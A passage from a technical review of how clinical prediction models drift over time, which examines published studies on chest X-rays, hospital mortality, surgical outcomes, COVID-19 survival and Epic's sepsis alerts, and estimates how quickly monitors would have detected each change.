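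AUROC hardly changed when the first wave arrived in March 2020. The combined detector raised alarms for the arrival of the virus and the end of the wave, but with a delay whose length the paper does not report. Part of the delay comes from the detector's use of 30-day periods. If the images changed on 15 March, nearly half of the period ending on 30 March would still consist of older images, and the first period without any would end in mid-April.

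The end of the wave set off an alarm because the reference period moves too. The detector compares each month's images with those from two months earlier, not with the images used to train the network. It compares June with April, so the absence of an alarm in June means only that the two months look alike. A monitor built this way can stop raising alarms while the patients are still very different from those in the training data.

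The hospital already knew about the changes when the alarm came. Kore's group says that both main changes, the hazy patches of COVID-19 in the lungs and the drop in patients with other diseases, were obvious to radiologists.

### A missed failure or a harmless change

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. That is true, but teams track performance to find out whether the model still works. If the model still works, a flat AUROC is the right result and the detector has flagged a harmless change. Badea and colleagues' monitor did much the same when they altered a network's internal state without altering its predictions.

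The change may not have been harmless, because averaging over 14 findings can hide a loss in one of them. If AUROC for a single finding fell from 0.85 to 0.75 and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.007. In the team's experiments with artificial shifts, scores for individual findings moved more than the averages, but they were also very noisy.

AUROC also does not change when findings become more or less common, as the label-shift example in the first section showed. The pandemic made one pattern of lung damage common within weeks and kept many other patients away, so the predicted probabilities could have become wrong even if the ranking did not get worse. The Brier score, which is sensitive to such errors, changed little under the artificial shifts. Kore's group suspects that the network was already poorly calibrated, which would make any further loss of calibration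 harder to detect.

The third problem is the labels, which software extracted from the radiologists' reports. None of the 14 stood for COVID-19. If the software matched none of the 14 findings to a report's description of the new disease, a prediction of "normal" would count as correct.

The replay therefore shows that the images changed and that the average ranking held up, but not that AUROC missed a failure. The team could have checked for one by having radiologists relabel a random sample of images from April 2020. Kore's group recommends using alarms similarly, to tell a hospital when new labels are worth paying for.

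An alarm can also show that an existing audit has gone out of date. In an example adapted from the paper, a hospital checks 100 alerts a month, 90 for men and 10 for women, because that is the mix of its patients. Seven of the men's alerts and two of the women's are false, or 9 percent overall. If the mix of patients reverses but the hospital keeps checking 90 men and 10 women, the audit still reports 9 percent, while the true figure is about 19 percent. (The paper prints 9.8 and 23 percent, which do not follow from its counts.)

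### How many X-rays it takes

In the artificial half of the study, Kore's group compared 4,000 reference images with 4,000 new ones. They replaced between 5 and 50 percent of the new images with images from one kind of patient. The combined detector detected the change when 5 percent of the images were replaced with those of patients aged 18 to 35, but only at 30 percent for patients over 65. The researchers call this a hint of inequity, because a monitor might protect some groups better than others.

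Much of the difference between the age groups comes from how the test was set up. People aged 18 to 35 made up 6 percent of patients, so adding 5 percent more patients, all from that group, nearly doubles its share. People over 65 made up 62 percent, and the same addition raises their share only to 64 percent. Measured in standard deviations, a 5 percent addition of young patients changes the mix about as much as a 25 percent addition of older ones. But the researchers could not explain why the detector picked up extra inpatients, who made up 57 percent of patients, better than extra outpatients, who made up 19 percent.

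The result also depended on sample size. When the team added men, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images in each sample. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once 40 percent of the new images were of the added men.

The hospital group's archive averages about 131 usable X-rays a day, so collecting 4,000 takes a month. A site with a third of that volume would need three months, and a hospital with 10 usable X-rays a day would need 13. Usable X-rays are those that passed the study's filters, which removed more than half of the original 527,887 images.

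A hospital can detect changes in its mix of patients much sooner by counting patients in its records. The last column of the table gives estimates of how many patients it would need in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the same change at the 5 percent significance level.

| Patients added | Usual share | Addition the image detector needed | Resulting share | Patients needed if counted directly |
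|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 6% | 5% | 11% | 540 |
| Over 65 | 62% | 30% | 73% | 260 |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 70% | 220 |
| Men | 50% (assumed) | 40% | 70% | 90 |

Testing the images makes more sense for changes that are not recorded in any field, such as a new disease or a scanner fault. The pandemic changed the images enough for the method to detect the shift with samples of only 500.

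### Laboratory tests at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a wider variety of changes. Their data cover 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto-area hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network used 91 inputs, including laboratory results, transfusions and imaging reports, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The study shares three authors and two hospitals with the X-ray study, so the two are not independent.

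The detector applied MMD to the network's outputs. Subasri's group chose this combination by testing several alternatives on artificial shifts, so its performance on the real changes did not influence the choice. They then compared patients from before and after each change, and used a 14-day rolling window to work out when the shift occurred.

Three of the changes involved laboratory tests. At one hospital, doctors began ordering fewer tests for BNP, a hormone released by a strained heart, and for D-dimer, a fragment left when a blood clot breaks down. The detector found both shifts. At two other hospitals, the laboratory switched to a high-sensitivity troponin test in February 2015, and the detector found no shift.

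The detector found no shift when the troponin test changed, the kind of change the first section used to introduce dataset shift. The new test may have made little difference to a model with 90 other inputs. But the detector examines only the distribution of the model's scores, so it would also have found nothing if the same scores had come to carry different risks. Subasri's group reports subgroup losses for the shifts that the detector found but not for the troponin change, so the paper doesn't show whether the detector missed a harmful shift or correctly ignored a harmless one.

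After the BNP and D-dimer changes, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. It also fell by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for diseases of the digestive system after the D-dimer change. The laboratory changes may not have caused these large losses. It is hard to see why fewer heart-failure tests would worsen predictions so much for neurological patients. The margins reported with the losses, such as 0.04 for nervous-system diseases, seem to describe the variation between five training runs of the network. If so, they leave out the variation that comes from having few deaths in a subgroup at a single hospital.

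The dates are also inconsistent, with one passage placing the BNP shift in 2015 and the D-dimer shift in 2018, and the description of the rolling-window analysis reversing them. Detection delay can't be calculated without a reliable date for the change. A hospital could notice this kind of shift without MMD, because a weekly count of BNP and D-dimer tests would show the drop and identify which input had changed.

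For COVID-19, the detector found no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. With a rolling window, it found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A long comparison period can easily hide a brief change, which is a reason to use short windows. But detection in April came too late to be a useful warning, since staff already knew about the pandemic.

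### Retraining after an alarm

Subasri's group also tested using alarms to decide when to retrain the model. They replayed hospital records from March 2019 to August 2020 and retrained the model whenever the detector found a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. Retraining requires labels even though the detector doesn't, and the best version used outcomes from the previous 60 days.

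The comparison favours the alarms, because the team tuned the method on the same period it was replaying. They adjusted the amount of recent data, the length of training, the p-value threshold and the number of patients in each test, settling on 0.01 for the threshold and 1,000 patients per test. A hospital starting in March 2019 could not have known that these settings would suit a pandemic a year later. Fixing the settings on one period and measuring the benefit on another would show how much of the benefit comes from the tuning.

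The size of the benefit is also in doubt. The paper reports that alarm-triggered retraining raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with the unchanged model, but the AUROCs it gives for the main disease groups lie between 0.75 and 0.87. If the retrained model had reached 0.87, the unchanged one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than chance. The decimal point may be misplaced, since a gain of 0.044 would be believable, but the journal does not appear to have published a correction.

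### Emergency admissions in Southampton

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied a model for the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England. The model predicts at triage, when staff sort patients by urgency, whether a patient will be admitted. The researchers trained it on 40,309 attendances from April 2019 onwards, then tested it on the next 37,367 and on 4,726 more from the start of the national lockdown on 23 March 2020 to the end of April.

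AUROC fell modestly, from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 during it. According to *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), a systematic review found values between 0.81 and 0.93 for models of this type, so even the lower figure is within that range.

The inputs changed before the loss of accuracy became visible. In the first weeks of March, the weekly AUROC showed no statistically significant drop, but there was already strong evidence that patients' behavior and the department's way of working had changed. Fewer people came in, and the drop was largest among those who walked in by themselves. The remaining patients were older and more likely to need admission.

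This could mean that the inputs gave an early warning, or that a week of data is too little to measure a small loss. The department saw about 850 patients a week during the lockdown. Scaling the study's confidence interval to a single week gives a margin of roughly ±0.027, nearly as large as the whole loss of 0.03. Waiting for labels added little to the delay, because an emergency department usually knows within hours whether it has admitted a patient.

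Average precision, which summarises how often predicted admissions prove correct, rose during the lockdown, so a team tracking that measure instead might have concluded that the model had improved. Duckworth and colleagues explain that it rose because a larger share of patients needed admission, which makes a prediction of "admit" more likely to be right even if the model is no better at telling patients apart. With the threshold set to catch 75 percent of admissions, the model gave more false alarms than before.

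The study mainly proposes tracking SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs so that the contributions add up to the score. The researchers rescaled the contributions to total 1 for each patient, since otherwise a rise in admissions would have increased them all, and plotted weekly averages. The importance of respiration rate and of how patients arrived rose before and during the lockdown. For arrival mode, this mostly reflects the loss of walk-in patients, which a simple count would also show. SHAP values are more useful for deciding which of many changed inputs affects the scores most. They cannot show whether an input has become a worse predictor of the outcome, as the section on missing labels explained. The study set no alarm threshold, so it gives no detection delay.

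### New codes for the same diseases

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) examines an administrative change, the 2015 move by American hospitals from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which they use to record diagnoses and procedures. The number of codes rose from about 13,000 to 68,000. The researchers used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, with 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019, 2.9 percent of which ended in death. To make the two versions comparable, they grouped the codes into broad chapters such as diseases of the circulatory system.

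Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of the inputs in each year and measure how far apart each pair of years is.
2. Train a separate model on each year to predict death in hospital, and test it on all twelve years.
3. Divide the years into two clusters according to their inputs, do the same according to the models' performance, and check whether the two divisions agree.

The split by inputs largely matched the split by performance. The inputs separated 2008–2014 from 2015–2019, while recall (the share of deaths that a model caught) separated 2008–2013 from 2014–2019. Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.02 for this agreement, and most other measures of performance gave similar results. Models also performed best on years from their own side of the change, so the change probably did affect them, even after the researchers had grouped the codes.

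The p-value makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. Under Fisher's test, the two divisions would match this well about 1.5 percent of the time if the years were shuffled. But neighbouring years resemble each other, so almost any slow change will divide the period into an earlier and a later part. A run of 12 years can be cut in two at 11 places, so a randomly placed cut for performance would land within a year of the cut for inputs 27 percent of the time.

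Despite its title, the study cannot show that the inputs gave an early warning. The method clusters all twelve years together, so nobody could have run it in 2015. It also works with whole years and has no alarm rule. MIMIC-IV disguises admission dates to protect patients, so the researchers had to estimate the year, and their estimate can be off by one in either direction. Fernández-Narro and colleagues warn that this may have made the break look sharper than it was, although their main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with the original three-year groups. Hospitals knew in advance when they would have to change codes, and they would have learned more from testing the model before the switch on records coded in the new system.

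### What the analyst already knows

In all of these studies, the researchers knew what had changed and roughly when. That knowledge can influence the choice of hospital, inputs, reference period and window length, even unintentionally. A window of 14 or 30 days suits a pandemic that transforms a hospital within a month, but it would work poorly for a population that ages over ten years, because each month looks almost the same as the one before.

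The known changes are unusually large or well documented, which is why researchers chose them. A detector that flags the shift caused by COVID-19 in April 2020 may still miss a broken data feed that affects one ward.

A detector's behavior in periods without a known change matters just as much, but there is little information about it in these studies. Kore and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the four years before the pandemic and did not correct their p-values for repeated testing. If they moved the window forward by 30 days at a time, the archive would provide about 58 comparisons, and a 5 percent significance level would produce about three false alarms. Subasri and colleagues tested every day for 550 days, so even with their stricter threshold of 0.01, they should expect five or six days of false alarms. Because consecutive windows share 13 of their 14 days, these false alarms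 would tend to come in runs, which could easily be mistaken for a real event.

The Southampton data include one signal from before the pandemic, an earlier peak in the importance of respiration rate that began in December 2019. The researchers suggest it may reflect the flu season. The model's AUROC was stable at the time, so the peak would have been a false alarm if treated as a warning about the model, though it might have been useful as a sign of flu.

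In a stricter replay, researchers would choose all the settings on early data and then run the detector over later years without adjusting anything. A separate team that had not seen the alarms would list the known changes and the periods in which performance fell. The researchers could then count every alarm, including those that matched nothing on the list. The Toronto archive, which spans about 556 weeks, would be long enough for this. A weekly test at the 5 percent level would give around 28 false alarms over that period even if nothing had changed. The study names four dated changes, the three in laboratory testing and the pandemic, so even if a detector caught all four, about seven in eight of its alarms would be false.

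## Calibration followed over years of patient outcomes

Replaying data from around a known event tests whether a detector responds to that event. Researchers can also measure how fast a model goes wrong, without picking a date in advance, by following it for years and comparing each prediction with the patient's outcome. Several of the longest such studies come from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has hospitals across the country.

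### Kidney injury and death among veterans

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models on VA admissions from 2003 to predict whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury in hospital. Some were regressions and others were machine learning models, including a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The team then tested each model on the next nine years of admissions.

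All seven models kept their ability to rank patients by risk, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the decline in calibration. Calibration got worse because the models predicted more kidney injury than occurred. This overprediction grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

Davis and colleagues found that growing overprediction was strongly linked to changes in the rate of kidney injury. Davis (2017) specifies that event rates were falling in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, the thesis behind this work. When the relation between predictors and outcome also changed, different types of model began to drift in different ways.

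A companion study, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018), followed models that predicted death within 30 days of admission. The models were built on 2006 data and followed from 2007 to 2013. Discrimination again held up, but calibration declined in every model except the neural network. This time the drift was associated with a change in the mix of patients.

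In the blood-marker example, every score stayed correct when the mix of patients changed because the model had the right risk for each kind of patient. Suppose instead that three equally large age groups have death risks of 2, 4 and 12 percent, and a model can fit only a straight line. The best line gives 1, 6 and 11 percent. The average prediction of 6 percent is right, although all three predictions are wrong. If the middle group grows to two-thirds of patients and the other two shrink equally, the average prediction is still 6 percent, but only 5 percent die. A more flexible model that had learned the three true risks would have stayed calibrated.

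This may be why the random forest and the neural network drifted less than most of the regressions. But flexibility doesn't help when the risk for a given kind of patient changes. The thesis also reports that a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which shrinks large coefficients, drifted about as little as the random forest in the mortality study, so the division isn't simply between regression and machine learning.

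### EuroSCORE and falling mortality

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. According to *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, it was not updated until twelve years after the original score. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites work by Hickey and colleagues on the logistic version, which quickly became outdated because patients' outcomes were improving rapidly. The formula kept its old coefficients as mortality fell, so it predicted too many deaths. The developers of QRISK, a score for heart attack and stroke risk, update it every year.

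*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* attributes EuroSCORE's drift to changing demographics instead. Better surgery would cause a concept shift, whereas a change only in the mix of patients would be a covariate shift.

The time a running chart would have saved depends on how many operations it covered. Suppose the score predicts an average mortality of 4 percent, and true mortality starts there and falls by a twentieth each year. For a registry with 30,000 operations a year, the score would predict 1,200 deaths a year. A chart with one point per year and limits at three standard deviations would raise an alarm in the second year, when deaths were almost 10 percent below the prediction. That would have been about ten years before EuroSCORE was updated.

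A single hospital with 1,000 operations a year would expect only 40 deaths, and the same chart would take about 13 years to raise an alarm. A CUSUM chart, which adds up the shortfall from year to year, would raise one in about the seventh year. Slow drift is much easier to detect when hospitals pool their outcomes.

Overprediction also distorts comparisons between hospitals. These usually use the standardised mortality ratio, the number of deaths divided by the number a model predicts. Suppose a hospital has 15 percent more deaths than it should, 57.5 instead of 50. If the model is out of date and predicts 62.5, the ratio is 0.92, and the hospital appears better than average.

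Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, link gradual drift to misleadingly optimistic evaluations of quality. They cite Minne and colleagues (2012), who used control charts to monitor the standardised mortality ratio of a classification tree, a model that sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions. A falling ratio, meaning fewer deaths relative to the number predicted, can reflect better care or an outdated model. In heart surgery, improved care made the model outdated. A hospital might want to keep the old model to measure its progress, but a patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to know the current risk.

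### A drift detector over ten years of surgery

The adaptive-window system that Davis and colleagues published in 2020 detected drift in simulations and case studies. Running it on real patients over a long period can also show how often and when it leads a team to change a model.

Davis and colleagues used the system in the 2025 study, which covers 1,739,666 surgical cases at VA facilities. They trained three random forests on cases from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed the models from 2014 to 2023. After each alarm, a separate procedure chose the simplest adequate correction or left the model unchanged.

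| Model | Outcome rate, 2014–2023 | AUROC at the start | Years with a recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.0% | 0.877 | 2014, 2018 |
| Readmission | 8.5% | 0.760 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) |
| Pneumonia | 2.3% | 0.851 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |

Eight of the 12 recalibrations happened in 2014 and 2020. The pandemic disrupted the rates of all three outcomes in 2020. A fixed annual schedule would have required about 30 updates, most of them in years when the detector triggered none, and would still have allowed only one per model in 2020. This supports the 2017 kidney study's recommendation that hospitals respond to periods of rapid drift instead of using fixed intervals.

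The updates in 2014 are harder to interpret because some of the first recalibrations may have corrected errors that were there from the start. On test cases from 2013, the year of training, the pneumonia model already predicted about 8 percent more cases than occurred. The mortality model had a similar error, though within the range of chance. The table also can't be used to count false alarms, because it leaves out any alarm after which the procedure kept the existing model, and nobody knows the true dates of the shifts.

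Recalibration kept the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models stable but did not restore their accuracy. It restored both for the readmission model but lowered its sensitivity. The readmission rate fell from 9.3 percent in 2013 to 7.3 percent in 2023. Without recalibration, the model's sensitivity rose over the years, as one would expect when a model overpredicts and so puts more patients above a fixed threshold, here 8.8 percent. Recalibration moved patients back below the threshold, and sensitivity ended up lower than at the start. A hospital that recalibrates a model should therefore also check whether its alert threshold is still appropriate.

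These results come from about 440 operations a day. A hospital with ten a day would record about three deaths a month, too few to detect anything but a very large change.

### COVID-19 survival in New York

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* covers a much faster change. Researchers at Northwell Health, a group of New York hospitals, had developed a survival calculator that staff there used for triage and planning. For the study, they rebuilt it on 7,346 patients admitted during the first seven weeks of the pandemic, then tracked its performance on another 25,677 patients over almost two years. The share of patients who died within 28 days fell from 23 percent in the first weeks to 11 percent in the later period.

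AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.772 on the first validation to 0.758 in the later period. The integrated calibration index (ICI), the average gap between predicted and observed risk, rose from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points. The later gap is almost the same as the 12-point fall in mortality, which suggests that the calculator was still predicting first-wave death rates.

The simplest correction, adjusting only the intercept, raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk together. It brought the average error down to 2.1 points, which is consistent with that explanation. Adjusting the slope as well reduced the error to 1.6 points, and refitting the whole model did hardly any better. A logistic regression and a model built from boosted decision trees had drifted almost as far, with errors of 11.6 and 10.9 points. A flexible model has little advantage when survival improves this much for nearly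 everyone.

The monitor checked calibration in the latest 2,000 patients, moving forward 500 at a time, and updated the model whenever the ICI exceeded 3 points. The original calculator had already exceeded this limit on its first validation, at a hospital left out of its development. So an immediate alarm was likely even without drift, but the later rise to 11.9 points is far too large to explain this way.

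The monitor's first check required 28-day outcomes for 2,000 patients. At the first wave's rate of about 178 admissions a day, 2,000 patients would arrive in 11 days. At the later average of 36 a day, they would take 55 days. With the 28-day wait added, the first possible alarm would come between six and twelve weeks after the calculator went into use, although the study describes the drift as detected "immediately". The researchers included the 28-day wait in their test and found that an earlier approach that ignored it gave overly optimistic results.

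The drift was large enough to affect decisions. In a decision curve analysis, the calculator without updates had a negative net benefit over a wide range of thresholds, so doctors would have done better without it. With updates, the net benefit was generally positive. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, the Cabanillas Silva study described earlier, found that calibration shifts for delirium and sepsis did not reduce clinical utility, but the data sets for those two conditions were small, so a modest loss would have been hard to see. To decide how urgent a correction is, a hospital needs to know how large the calibration error is and whether it affects patients near the threshold.

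### Groups that drift apart

A model can be stable on average and still get worse for some patients, so Davis and colleagues also tracked the surgical models separately for men and women and for Black and White patients. They use the term "fairness drift" for a change over time in the gap between groups.

The pneumonia model's accuracy declined for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. In 2013 accuracy had been 1.3 percentage points higher for Black patients, so the gap seems to have reversed before it widened. Recalibration improved accuracy in both groups, but the gap remained.

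Whether the models performed better for women or men depended on the measure. All three original models were more accurate for women at the start, and this difference grew. Recalibration brought the difference nearly back to its original size in the readmission model, reduced it in the mortality model and did not reduce it in the pneumonia model. Sensitivity, however, was initially 14 points lower for women than for men in the readmission model and 18 points lower in the pneumonia model. Women have these complications less often, so a model with one threshold for everyone tends to flag fewer women, which avoids false alarms but misses more cases.

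Calibration moved in the opposite direction from accuracy. The gap between men and women narrowed at first, but only because the original pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men while staying about the same for women. Recalibration then helped men more than women, and the gap returned. The wider gap after the update did not mean that women were worse off, so teams need to look at each group's performance as well as the difference between groups.

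A monitor for the whole population mostly reflects the largest group, and about 91 percent of the surgical patients were men. If average calibration error rose by 5 points for women and stayed the same for men, the overall average would rise by less than half a point. A separate monitor for women would show the full change, but collecting enough data would take much longer. Even in this national system, it takes about seven weeks to accumulate 2,000 operations on women, compared with less than five days for 2,000 operations on all patients. A hospital with ten operations a day and the same share of women would take about six years.

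Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They used a stricter significance level of 0.01 but did not correct for the many comparisons, so some of the separate trends could be chance findings.

### Slow drift and sudden change

The next table compares the models. The times for EuroSCORE and the New York calculator are the estimates worked out above.

| Model | Followed | Change in AUROC | Change in calibration | When outcomes would reveal it |
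|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, regressions | 2004–2012 | No clear loss | Overprediction grew | Gradually, over years |
| Kidney injury, random forest and neural network | 2004–2012 | No clear loss | Overprediction stayed small | Little growth to detect |
| Death after admission, seven models | 2007–2013 | No clear loss | Worse in all but the neural network | Gradually, over years |
| EuroSCORE | 12 years to its update | – | Predicted too many deaths | About 2 years in a large registry |
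| New York calculator | 2020–2022 | −0.014 | Average error rose by 7.2 points | 6 to 12 weeks |
| Readmission after surgery | 2014–2023 | – | Got worse, then restored by updates | First recalibration within a year |

In most of these studies, calibration got worse while AUROC stayed nearly the same. Kopanitsa also found that calibration declined before discrimination did in four deployed systems.

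Outcome tracking suits slow drift because a delay of several weeks matters little when a model takes years to become inaccurate. Suppose a model predicts a 10 percent risk for each of 50 patients a day, outcomes take 30 days, and a monitor raises an alarm when the event rate among the latest 2,000 patients with known outcomes reaches 12 percent. If the true risk starts at 10 percent and rises by one percentage point a year, it reaches 12 percent after two years. The alarm comes about 50 days later because outcomes take time to arrive and the window includes earlier patients, whose risk was lower. In that time, the risk rises by only another 0.14 percentage points.

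If the risk instead jumps from 10 to 15 percent overnight, the same monitor needs 800 patients from after the change before its average reaches 12 percent. Those patients take 16 days to arrive, and their outcomes take another 30 days, so the alarm comes on day 46. The delay is about the same as before, but by then the hospital has given 2,300 patients risk estimates that are a third too low.

Without a monitor, people are also more likely to notice a sudden change than a gradual one. Doctors in New York could see without a calibration chart that fewer of their patients were dying, although they may not have known how outdated this had made the calculator. When mortality falls a little each year, the change from week to week is too small to notice, and a score can stay in use for a decade after its predictions become misleading. An alarm that takes two years can then still come many years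 before people would otherwise notice the problem.

This advantage disappears if the monitor's reference period moves forward with the patients, as it did in the chest X-ray replay. The New York monitor avoided this by using a fixed limit on the gap between predicted and observed risk.

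## Documented failures and whether a monitor would have caught them

Accounts of real failures can be used to estimate a monitor's lead time. No hospital or company was running the monitors considered here when these failures happened, so all conclusions about what a monitor would have done are this report's own inferences from the published figures.

### Epic's sepsis alerts in spring 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, which makes the record software in many American hospitals. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and the University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff at a score of 6 or higher. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, report that the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

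Karandeep Singh, who led the hospital's committee for clinical models, told Piatek that nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable" (*Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

Wong and colleagues later counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, with at most one per patient per day. Their weekly figures are enough to build a control chart. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, an average of 9.03 percent of patients had an alert on a given day. The standard deviation between weeks was 0.43 percentage points, so a limit three standard deviations above the average is 10.32 percent. The number of alerts averaged 921 a day with a standard deviation of 42, which gives a limit of 1,047.

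| Week starting (days after first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share with an alert | Share that departures alone could produce | Chart over its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 8 earlier weeks | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% | – | – |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 9.4% | Neither |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 10.7% | Share |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 13.4% | Share |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 13.9% | Both |
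| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 14.2% | Both |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | 14.1% | Both |

A weekly point is complete only at the end of the week, so the share chart would have raised its alarm on day 14, one to two weeks before Michigan paused the alerts. In the week starting on day 14, the count chart stayed five alerts a day below its limit. It would have raised its alarm on day 28, when the hospital had already paused the alerts or was about to.

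The nurses complained before the hospital acted, so a monitor would have had a shorter lead over their complaints than over the pause. Nobody has published the date of their first complaint.

At the first alarm, the share also exceeded its limit only slightly, by the equivalent of 24 alerts a day, or one per hospital. A CUSUM chart with common settings (an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five) would have reached only 4.2 that week and raised its alarm a week later. Eight weeks are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. When that uncertainty is included, an unchanged process would cross the upper limit about once in 80 weeks instead of once in 740.

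The usual p-chart formula would have made matters worse because its limits are too narrow. With about 71,000 patient-days a week, they are only 0.32 percentage points either side of the average, and five of the eight baseline weeks fall outside them. The formula assumes independent observations, but many patients stay for several days and keep triggering alerts, and infections are seasonal.

### What the first alarm would have detected

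Hospitals were cancelling planned surgery at the time, and patients admitted for it seldom have sepsis. If the patients missing from the wards would never have triggered an alert, and nothing else changed, the same 921 alerts would be spread over fewer patients. The fifth column of the table shows the resulting percentages. In the week from day 7, the drop in patients alone could produce a share of 10.7 percent, slightly more than the 10.6 percent observed.

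So the alarm on day 14 may have had nothing to do with the model. A team investigating it would have found that the hospital had emptied its beds on purpose, and might reasonably have stopped investigating. Patients leaving cannot explain the rise in the number of alerts, but that rise became clear only in the week from day 21. Wong and colleagues make the same distinction, attributing the higher share to cancelled surgery and sicker patients and treating the 43 percent increase in total alerts as the sign of a heavier burden.

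For a nurse, however, the share of patients with alerts may matter more than the total number of alerts. If each nurse still has five patients, a rise from 9 to 20.5 percent means about one alert a day instead of one every two days, regardless of how many beds are empty elsewhere. A hospital could reasonably set a limit on alerts per nurse and act when alerts exceed it, whatever the cause.

Pooling 24 hospitals also makes the chart look more sensitive than one hospital's chart would be. If the weekly scatter is independent between hospitals, a hospital with 1,000 patients would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points and a limit of 13.1 percent. If its alerts rose as the average did, the alarm would come on day 21, at most a week before the pause. A hospital of the study's average size, 425 patients, would have a limit of 15.4 percent and no alarm until day 28. Shared causes such as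 influenza would narrow the difference between the pooled chart and a single hospital's, but Wong and colleagues found that the change in alerts varied more among smaller hospitals.

### Whether the alerts became less accurate

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which Singh co-wrote, calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to the changed link between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) treats the increase in alerts as a measure of the model's deterioration. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) also attributes the deactivation to a change in predictive performance, and recommends evaluating performance repeatedly.

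But Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and an increase in alerts does not show whether accuracy changed. The patients still in hospital were sicker, and more than a quarter of those admitted with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Some of the extra alerts must have been for patients in real danger. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, cite later work that found similar discrimination in patients with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts, so AUROC might have stayed flat throughout.

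Outcomes might have arrived in time. With the delay of 3 to 14 days that Kopanitsa reported for sepsis, a hospital would know the outcomes of all patients from days 7 to 13 by day 16 at the earliest and day 27 at the latest. Deciding what counts as sepsis is harder. A patient whose organs fail because of the coronavirus, and who gets antibiotics as a precaution, can meet a formal definition of sepsis without having the bacterial infection that the hospital's response was designed for. The alert would then count as correct even though it may have prompted the wrong care.

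Doctors could have settled the question by reviewing alerts from before and during the first wave. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, about 12 percent of patients with an alert turned out to have sepsis. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 6 percent, a hospital would need to review about 350 patients from each period. Reviewing all 700 or so at ten minutes each would take a clinician nearly 120 hours, in the month when clinicians had the least time to spare.

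Input monitors would probably have raised alarms within the first two weeks as well, since the patients' ages, temperatures and breathing rates were all likely to change. But those alarms would only have reflected the pandemic, which staff already knew about. Records of missing or late data would have shown nothing, because no account of the case mentions a fault in the data feed.

The nurses did well by comparison, noticing the increase in alerts within weeks. Their complaint that the alerts had become unmanageable gave the hospital the information it needed to make a decision. A chart of alert volume might have saved a few days and would have confirmed the increase, but it could not have shown that the model had become less accurate.

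### A model that was weak before anything changed

The same model had a more serious problem before the pandemic. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Singh and his colleagues measured 0.63 in nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model triggered an alert for almost one patient in five, and staff would have had to assess about eight of these patients to find one with sepsis.

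Much of the gap comes from how the two groups defined sepsis. Epic's developers identified it from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

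Kamran and colleagues examined the timing more closely in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020. They took each patient's highest score up to three points: discharge, the moment the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and, the earliest, the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as such a sign.

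| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
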